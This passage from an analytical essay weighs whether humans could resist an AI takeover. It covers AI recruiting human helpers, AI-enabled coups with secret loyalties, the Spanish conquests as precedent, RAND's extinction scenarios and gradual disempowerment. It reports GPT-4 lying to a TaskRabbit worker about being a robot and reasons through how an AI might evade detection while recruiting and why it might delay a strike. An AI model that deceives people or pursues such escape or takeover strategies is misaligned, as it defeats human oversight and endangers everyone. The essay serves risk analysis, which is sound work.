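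If people object when an AI has only a modest lead, its growth has delayed the contest and made it harder for them to win, but they can still look for common weaknesses, cut off electricity and call on other AI systems. If nobody objects until the AI is far stronger than everyone else, the outcome may be settled before any fighting starts. The AI would still face contested steps, but the sceptic's calculation would offer little comfort if people had a 99% chance of failing to stop it at each one.

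People have by far their best chance while the AI still needs their money, chips and permission. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models to make a decision at that stage easier. Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits on measures such as loss, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response and agrees that people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

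A limit on loss alone would be easy to get around. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into the later stages of training, which raise a model's abilities without lowering its loss and have their own alignment problems. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods, then advance suddenly when it ended.

It is also hard to decide when to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's estimate of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on the most advanced AI now, while they improve security and alignment, because stopping in the middle of a rapid acceleration would be much more costly. Erdil thinks it is too early, and if Erdil is right about the likely pace, a pause now would give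 up useful technology for little benefit. But if Christiano is right, AI may be able to proceed without human permission by the time the evidence is clearer.

This early contest would be mainly between people. Those who wanted to slow down would have to persuade or overrule companies and governments that feared falling behind. If they failed, a misaligned AI could benefit without opposing anyone.

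## Catastrophe with human help

People would probably be on both sides of the later contests too. Even an AI that wanted to harm most people might find some who would help it, whereas the sceptic pictures AI on one side and humanity on the other.

Human help matters because an insider may meet no resistance at a step where an AI acting from outside would. Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to get around an air gap, for example, but people have carried malware across one. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges until security researchers discovered it in 2010, got into a plant with no internet connection, probably on a USB drive that somebody plugged in. RAND researchers think an AI trying to cause human extinction would need people's help, which it might get by persuasion or deception.

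### Helpers who don't know whom they serve

An AI could hire couriers, electricians, laboratory technicians and lawyers online for work that looks harmless. These workers would have no reason to resist, and the AI could rent a warehouse instead of seizing one. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The favour was trivial, and researchers had to operate the site for the model.

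The AI would still have to get past people and companies that look for misuse, such as bank staff who check new customers or companies that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Someone who saw several parts of the plan might also work out what they were for. Unwitting helpers are most useful before an attack, because most would stop once they understood what was happening. The AI would have to fight any remaining battles without them.

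### Helpers who are bribed or threatened

A corrupt employee can do things that no innocent contractor would, such as handing over a password or ignoring an alarm. With this help, an AI would not have to defeat the locks and guards protecting a particular building or network. It could pay for the help with money it had earned, or blackmail people into helping after reading their private messages.

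But each human helper might report the plan, just as each hidden AI might give itself away, so a larger conspiracy is harder to keep secret.

Finding helpers may be even riskier. Suppose one person in 100 agrees to help, and one in 1,000 of those who refuse starts an investigation by reporting the approach. To find ten helpers, the AI would have to approach about 1,000 people. About 990 would refuse, and the chance that none of them starts an investigation is about 37% (0.999⁹⁹⁰). The AI could improve those odds by choosing people with debts or secrets. It could also pose as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, so that any report would send the police after the wrong suspect.

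### Helpers who sympathise

Some people might help an AI because they agree with it, and such people can be very reliable. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union because he believed in communism, and he confessed only in 1950. People might sympathize with an AI because they believe it deserves rights, hate a government, or feel affection for a particular chatbot.

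In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the complaints, but a company could find it hard to switch off a popular model even if the model did nothing to defend itself.

Sympathisers would therefore help an AI mainly by preventing other people from agreeing to act. They might also buy the property that Karnofsky imagines AI copies using as a safe base. A government willing to ignore the protests could still cut off the electricity, unless the people it relied on to do so were sympathisers.

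### Can AI talk people into helping?

How many people an AI could recruit depends partly on how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

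The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This is a rare test of whether people can adapt to an AI that has beaten them. The coaching helped only a little. The researchers estimate that the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

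The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, at about 50 words every 90 seconds instead of almost 300 words at once. AI seems to win by saying more, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

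In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months. They detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

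AI is much less persuasive when it has to persuade people secretly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The third used only the ordinary chatbot. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A covert chatbot has to wait for the right subject to come up, and it can't keep arguing without revealing that it is trying to persuade.

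Reaching people secretly is easier than changing their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments in an online debate forum over four months. The personas inferred users' age, ethnicity and politics from old posts and invented life stories for themselves. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found little sign that AI had persuaded many people outside such studies. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. One campaign's text-message chatbot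 is more informative. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

### Why the experiments don't measure recruitment

None of these studies measures willingness to join a harmful plan. People risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the donors were giving away a bonus they had just received. Someone who helped an AI attack a power grid would risk prison. They might also have to keep helping for months, and the effect of one conversation would probably fade in that time.

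Changing someone's beliefs doesn't necessarily change what they do, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. But arguing for a conspiracy had little effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, though an AI pursuing its own goals would have no reason to refuse.

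Averages can also make recruitment look harder than it is. A political campaign has to move a large share of voters, but an AI might need only 20 helpers. If it contacted a million people and got the same response as the campaign's chatbot, between 1,700 and 3,400 of them would talk to it for at least an hour. To get 20 helpers, it would have to recruit about one in every 85 to 170 of those people. But sending a million messages would leave plenty of evidence. The experiments excluded bribes, threats and friendships built over years, all of which human recruiters use.

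These results don't refute Weisiger's claim that no message can make people act against their core interests, since few people have a core interest at stake in a survey question. But a person with large debts may think that helping an AI is in their interest. An AI that failed to persuade someone to join an attack could also hire them by lying about what the work was for. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes such manipulation, which deceives people, from persuasion, which gives them reasons they can inspect.

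Some evidence supports Weisiger's other suggestion, that people resist more when they suspect AI propaganda. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning on 3,208 people and found that it made them harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that simply labelling a message as AI-written doesn't help. People may be responding more to the attempt to influence them than to its coming from a machine.

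The experiments don't contradict Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy. A 14-minute conversation is a short task by their definition, because researchers can measure the result immediately. An AI might be excellent at such conversations and still struggle to sustain a conspiracy for five years.

### AI-assisted coups

The most powerful helpers would be people who directed an AI for their own ends. The AI wouldn't have to escape, and its owners could give it money, computers and legal authority. The owners would still face opposition from everyone outside their group. Anyone who wants to rule a country has always needed a great deal of cooperation, though a terrorist may need little.

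In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025, that AI could remove this check on power. If machines replaced soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse. The three researchers describe three ways this could happen:

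1. A head of state or general replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader no longer has to win over officers or civil servants, but still has to get the replacements past legislators, courts and the people losing their jobs.
2. Someone at an AI company builds a secret loyalty into its models. The models pass security tests, the armed forces start using them, and they later turn on the government. Soldiers have no chance to object beforehand, but the plotter has to deceive colleagues and inspectors for as long as the loyalty stays hidden.
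3. A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy. They no longer need a large staff of experts, but they may still have to defeat the existing army.

The first two routes might not require an entire robot army. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene.

AI could make a coup easier even if it were no more obedient than the officers it replaced. Ten human commanders who each had an independent 80% chance of obeying would all obey only about 11% of the time, as with the ten-step plan in the first section, and one who refused on grounds of conscience could stop the coup. Ten copies of one model would probably make the same decision, so all ten might obey 80% of the time.

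By the same reasoning, AI could make coups much harder. A model that refused orders to help with a coup 99% of the time would leave the plotters with a 1% chance, and they couldn't sway it with a promotion or threats to its family. Whether replacing people with AI makes coups easier or harder therefore depends on what developers train the AI to refuse and whether anyone can secretly retrain it.

There is good reason to doubt that a coup could happen without warning in a country that still relied mostly on people. Replacing an army with machines takes years and everyone can see it happening, the machines have to be built in factories, and other countries would have AI of their own. These obstacles are less reassuring if governments adopt the machines for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival. They might do this lawfully and with public support, and perhaps nobody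 would plan a coup until the means already existed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, even when the company's own leaders order it. They also want independent experts to inspect models for secret loyalties, and more than one group to have access to the most capable systems. They want governments to require military AI to follow the law and to buy critical systems from several suppliers. If one of four equal suppliers had built a secret loyalty into its systems, its owner would control a quarter of the machines and the others could resist.

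Each safeguard has a drawback. Armies may not want weapons that could misclassify a lawful order as unlawful during a battle. An AI that decides which orders are legitimate is also harder to control, which is dangerous if it is misaligned. And giving more people access to powerful AI makes a coup less likely but gives more of them the means to build a biological weapon.

A successful coup that left a person really in charge wouldn't be an AI takeover, but it could still permanently disempower everyone else. A ruler with machines to do the work and the policing would have little to fear from strikes or mutinies. A coup would also give a misaligned AI an opportunity, because the plotters couldn't ask many people to check its work without risking exposure, so they would have to trust it. The AI could obey them until nobody else was able to stop it, and then keep the power they had unknowingly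 helped it win.

### The Spanish conquests

In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that small groups have conquered large regions with only modest advantages. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The three men had better weapons and ships than their opponents, but this was long before the Industrial Revolution, and at first Cortés and Pizarro knew very little about the places they were invading. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI with a small share of the world's resources might be able to take over too.

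But Cortés had far more than 500 people on his side. The state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought him at first and then joined him. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, and without its help the expedition would probably have ended. When he returned to besiege the city, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies.

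In the 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories mainly to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. He thinks the invaders would very likely have failed if any one of these had been missing. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor as emperor. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the Inca ruler a few years before Pizarro's invasion. The ruler's sons then fought a civil war, which had only just ended when Pizarro arrived.

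After readers pressed him on the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that such takeovers may be possible mainly in times of chaos and disruption. Disease can't explain Albuquerque's victories, since people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. But Albuquerque took ports and fortresses and left the great inland states alone, so his case is a weaker precedent for ruling the world.

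Luck also affects which expeditions people remember. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated him in a night attack and recruited most of his men. Eight years later Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. An estimate of the odds of conquest based only on Cortés and Pizarro will be much too high.

The conquests therefore support only part of the argument against the adversarial bound. They show that an invader doesn't have to be stronger than everyone it ends up ruling, because its opponents may not think of themselves as one side. Tlaxcala's leaders weren't betraying a common native side when they fought the Aztecs. Similarly, a government that used a misaligned AI against a rival might believe it was only defending its country.

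But Cortés still had to beat people who fought back. He fought for two years, lost a major battle and needed help to recover. His allies improved his odds in the fighting that remained. An AI in his position would have had many chances to fail, and its helpers could have changed sides. That happened to the Spaniards in Peru. They made Manco Inca emperor in 1533, expecting him to obey, but three years later he raised a huge army and besieged them in Cuzco for months. They survived partly because other native groups stayed with them.

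People today also know more than Cortés's allies did. The Tlaxcalans had no way of knowing what Spanish rule had already done to the Caribbean islands, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for instance, wanted to work with China against a rogue AI. A warning might not have changed Tlaxcala's decision, though. Its leaders defeated their enemy and kept considerable self-government under Spanish rule, so the alliance may have been a reasonable choice by their own standards. They couldn't have foreseen that epidemics would kill most of central Mexico's people over the next century.

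## Extinction and lasting control after a first strike

Those epidemics didn't wipe out the people of central Mexico. More than a million Mexicans still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans, five centuries after conquest and disease arrived. A devastating first strike by an AI could also leave survivors. How much the AI would still have to do depends on whether its goal was to kill many people, kill everyone, or rule the survivors.

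Public warnings about AI are often about human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Estimates that high make sense only if an AI could kill everyone, including the survivors of a first strike.

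### RAND's search for an extinction threat

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, was published in May 2025. As Vermeer describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

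They first considered nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, some people would probably survive and could rebuild. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. So an AI could succeed at the extremely difficult task of seizing nine guarded arsenals and still not cause extinction.

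The team was less sure about disease. They thought that pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. But the AI would then have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they couldn't determine whether such pathogens were a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

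The third case was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, though they couldn't say what AI would add to it.

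The heating case differs from the other two because nobody would have to hunt for survivors. The contest with humans would come before the catastrophe, since the AI would have to hide a huge chemical industry from international monitors for as long as production took, and governments that discovered the factories could close them.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

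1. The aim of causing it.
2. Control of the physical systems that would do the damage, such as chemical plants or weapons.
3. The ability to get people's help, by persuasion or deception, and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They thought the attempt would fail if any of these was missing, and that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not the threat came from AI.

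"Conclusively" sets a very high standard. A plan with a 10% chance of killing everyone would not meet it, but would be a very good reason to worry. The study mostly examined the three methods one at a time, though it acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them so that one method reached people who had survived another. It also noted that a small, impoverished population might not survive the next natural disaster. Extinction could therefore come long after the AI had stopped trying to cause it.

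### How many survivors are enough

Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 of 8.2 billion people alive, an attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of them.

The 800,000 survivors would be in a weak position because they would be scattered. A town of 10,000 people would have one survivor, and a city of ten million would have 1,000, who would have to find each other after the food and water had stopped arriving. An island community of 3,000 that the disease never reached would be in a much better position than 3,000 survivors spread across a continent. The attacker's main problem would therefore be people who had avoided infection altogether.

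### Survival without victory

In 1918 the governor of American Samoa heard about the influenza pandemic and closed the territory to outsiders. Nobody there died of the disease. A ship brought it to neighbouring Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population.

Isolation of this kind is a form of adaptive opposition that works without defeating anyone. It also needs fewer of the five conditions in the first section, because the islanders wouldn't have to know who had released a disease, and each community could close its borders whether or not the others agreed to.

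Having to win many contested steps also works against the attacker, because humanity could recover if even one community able to rebuild survived. Suppose there are 200 such communities. If an AI has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is about 0.004% (0.95²⁰⁰). At 99% it is about 13%, and at 99.9% about 82%. Assuming independence favors humanity, though, because an AI with the satellites and aircraft to find one hidden village could probably find most of the others.

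Influenza also didn't search for the Samoans. An AI whose machines still worked could keep searching for decades, and each community would have to stay hidden all that time. If the AI found 10% of the remaining communities every year, only about one of the 200 would be left after 50 years. Isolation, though good protection against a disease, would therefore be much weaker protection against such an AI.

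### People who can't stay at home

Most people can isolate themselves only if others keep supplying electricity, water and food. In the RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 16 million of these "vital workers". The researchers examine whether equipment such as masks, air cleaners and shelters could protect enough of these workers in three near-worst-case pandemics, which they call fast, silent and saturating.

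The team assumed that the disease kills everyone it infects, although they aren't confident that such a disease is biologically possible. They also assumed an almost perfect response, in which the government acts as soon as the first person dies, everyone except vital workers avoids all contact outside their household, and a vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days later.

In the fast pandemic, infections double every 3.43 days. This is an estimate of how quickly COVID-19 spread in China's Hubei province after the lockdowns of January 2020. Going from one infected worker to half of the 16 million means multiplying the number of infections by eight million, which takes:

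t = 3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

So even near-perfect distancing fails about seven weeks before the vaccine arrives. The formula is deliberately simple and ignores how a disease slows down as it runs out of people to infect. By the same formula, if infections doubled only every 5.7 days, fewer than half of the workers would have caught the disease by day 130.

Masks and clean air could slow it much more than that, because their effects multiply. In the team's model, the number of germs a worker inhales is inversely proportional to:

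(protection from the worker's own mask) × (protection from the infected person's mask) × (rate at which germs leave the air)

If two people wore masks that each let through one particle in 100, exposure between them would fall 10,000-fold. Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable masks that filter air in both directions. They also recommend cleaning the air in vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing it 2.5 times an hour, which removes about 92% of airborne germs each hour. *The Four Pillars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the extreme case where everyone has a sealed suit with its own oxygen. Even a highly contagious and lethal disease would then do little damage, whether or not anyone found the attacker.

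The silent pandemic infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, so people wouldn't know to wear their masks. To raise the alarm before 1% of people have caught the disease, the RAND team suggests searching for unfamiliar genetic material in aircraft sewage from ten major airports and in daily nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Each system might cost roughly $130 million a year. Remote communities would need the warning too, since American Samoa could close its port only because the news arrived before the virus.

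A saturating pandemic would be the hardest to survive, because the pathogen multiplies in the environment. A community might close its borders after the disease had already entered. People would need fully sealed suits, and shelters that pump in filtered air to keep outside air from leaking in. Researchers have not settled basic questions about how well these would work, and the team recommends building and testing prototypes.

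Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defences against all three are plausible and that a single government could afford them. This is good evidence that people could resist a pandemic without outwitting whoever started it. But their conclusion is about what preparation could achieve, not what would happen today. In a real pandemic, many vital workers would stay at home out of fear or to look after their families. Unlike a virus, an AI might also interfere with the defences, for instance by cutting off the electricity to the shelters.

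Several proposals from 2026 try to close the gap between the defenses that are possible and those that exist. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes an August RAND report with nine measures to restrict access to dangerous information and materials, look for signs of misuse, and deter attackers, partly by making the public harder to harm. Steph Guerra, who led the work, said AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but hadn't yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center that month also recommended preventing attacks and becoming more resilient to them.

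Many experts see early warning as the most urgent need. In ten RAND exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, the 119 participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning above every other capability (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) calls for investment in AI that would help detect diseases, develop treatments and trace an attack to its source.

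These proposals mainly address people who misuse AI. Some of the safeguards would also obstruct a hostile AI, although an AI with a helper inside a laboratory might get around the limits on materials. The usefulness of masks and early warning doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

### Who would keep the machines running?

An AI would need many of the same vital workers. Patel and colleagues trace how one essential service depends on another: farms need fertiliser, fertiliser plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need transport. Data centres also need electricity, and replacement parts from factories around the world. The RAND extinction study, as The Sociable quotes it, concluded that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

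An AI that struck too early could therefore kill billions of people and then lose power while the survivors were still hiding, which would leave it unable to cause extinction. If it cared about its own survival, it would have a strong reason to wait.

How long it would have to wait is disputed. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) argues that an AI population able to survive and grow indefinitely without people is plausible within five to ten years. Such a population would need mines, factories and chip plants, and robots to run and repair them. Cotra debated the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, Lee thinks it could take 50 years or longer, because progress in robotics and self-driving cars has been slower than people expected.

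Cotra's shorter estimate depends on AI speeding up the physical work. In the interview summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, Cotra expects AI to surpass the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. Such systems could use human workers to build robots. Cotra thinks that within another year or two, the AI systems might be able to make chips, carry out repairs and gather raw materials without human labour.

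If Lee is right, an AI that wanted everyone dead would have to keep a large workforce alive for decades, and those workers could refuse to work or sabotage the machines. If Cotra is right, this protection could disappear in the 2030s, and people might remove it themselves for ordinary commercial reasons. RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that a hostile AI may one day be able to take control of millions of robots through a software update. But robots that can carry boxes may not be able to run a chip factory.

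An AI may also not need to be fully self-sufficient. If it didn't mind shutting down after killing everyone, it would only have to outlast the survivors of its first strike. It might manage that with a few years' supply of spare parts, some solar panels and enough machines to keep searching for them.

### If control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied that the RAND team had tested the wrong order of events. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could also take control first and then cause extinction by any method and at any speed. It also objected that a superintelligence might not limit itself to the three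 methods that RAND researchers had thought of.

Later events in the Netherlands support this argument about order. Dutch officials registered the country's Jews for the occupiers, who then murdered about three-quarters of them. People in that position can do little to resist, because they have no army, they can't move freely, and the killers know where they live. They also can't isolate themselves, because the enemy already runs the harbours they would need to close.

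The figure of 0.01% makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered after five days of fighting, to an army that had already broken through their defences and was threatening to bomb Utrecht. German rule lasted only five years, because other countries kept fighting. Humanity would have no outside allies, but an AI would have to make every country surrender, including those with nuclear weapons.

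The reply therefore depends entirely on whether people would lose control. If they can keep it, an AI never gets the chance to kill them at its own pace. If they can't, the number of hidden villages left after a pandemic matters much less. Neither the Observatory nor the RAND study settles whether an AI could take control, but the RAND study gives a fairly good reason to doubt that a surprise attack would quickly kill everyone.

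Greenblatt's estimates fit the Observatory's order of events. He puts the chance of human extinction at 25% if an AI takes over, and about 15 percentage points of that come from industrial growth after the AI has won. The AI might use up or destroy the environment people live in without aiming to kill them. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he gives only a 5% chance that the takeover itself does.

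Even if an AI gained lasting control, human extinction wouldn't be certain. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them. That might not hold if several AIs were racing to expand and any that slowed down would fall behind.

### How many wins each outcome needs

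The table compares what an AI would still have to do after a successful first strike.

| Outcome | What remains to be done | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Perhaps nothing | People who limit the damage, with masks or vaccines for example |
| Extinction soon afterwards | Reach every group that could rebuild, without human maintainers | Any group that stays out of reach |
| Lasting rule by force | Defeat or prevent every serious revolt | Any revolt that succeeds |
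| Lasting rule by consent | Keep people content or dependent | People who change their minds while they still have the means to act |
| Extinction after lasting rule | Use the control it already has | Probably nobody |

Human opposition does less to limit mass death than to prevent extinction or lasting control. Sotala sets the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths, or about one person in 820. An attack could fall far short of extinction and still be the deadliest event in history. People could reduce the death toll by responding well, but they couldn't save those who died before anyone understood what was happening.

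Hidden communities are the biggest obstacle to rapid extinction. The AI would have to find each one and overcome any resistance while the power stations and factories it relied on were failing. The main exception among RAND's cases is heating the whole planet, which the AI would have to prepare in secret for a long time.

Lasting rule by force lies somewhere in between. The AI would face the difficulty of occupying a hostile country everywhere at once, for as long as it ruled. If people had a 1% chance of overthrowing it each year, they would have about a 63% chance within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For its rule to be permanent, the yearly chance would have to keep falling. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years, people would have only about an 18% chance of ever succeeding. Better surveillance, more robots, or killing most of its subjects might lower the chance in this way, although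 Greenblatt notes that an AI could also spare people to keep human allies.

Rule by consent might involve no fighting. If people relied on AI for their income, food and safety, they might have little wish to revolt, and the AI might never have needed a first strike.

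## Loss of control without an attack

People could come to rely on AI for nearly everything through a series of ordinary decisions, without any AI trying to take power. A company might replace its accountants with AI, a ministry might let software draft its regulations, and a lonely person might talk to a chatbot instead of the neighbours. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that decisions like these could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If they are right, premise 3 of the sceptic's argument is false for this kind of catastrophe, because no AI would have to defeat anyone.

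### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't work without people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to repeat it, so an institution that badly harms these people will eventually harm itself.

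AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people would have much less other work to move to.

Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If companies replaced workers with AI, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The change might look harmless at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything.

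Culture has a similar safeguard. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out, because it loses the people who spread it. But if AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful belief could spread without human followers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that people working with AI might outcompete people working alone even if the AI distorted their judgement. A growing share of important work would then no longer reflect what people value.

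Governments depend on their citizens for money and obedience. Replacing soldiers and police with machines would remove people who might refuse an order, as it would in an AI-assisted coup. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might no longer understand them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems, so there would be no single system to stop.

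### A state that doesn't need its taxpayers

Some governments already depend little on taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil or gas revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to make governments less dependent on taxing citizens in a similar way. The table shows how this might happen in an invented country that taxes all income at 30% and pays benefits tax-free.

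| Billions of dollars a year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax on profits and other income | 120 | 855 |
| Benefits paid to the public | 0 | 600 |
| Wages after tax, plus benefits | 420 | 705 |

Most people would welcome this. They have 68% more to spend, and after paying the benefits the government still has $300 billion for everything else.

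But ordinary people have lost most of their bargaining power. Before automation, a general strike would cost the government at least 60% of its revenue, and more if idle factories stopped making profits. After automation, it would cost 5%. The government also now provides about 85% of what ordinary people live on, and could threaten to stop paying. They could still vote it out, but the government would lose less than before by cancelling the election.

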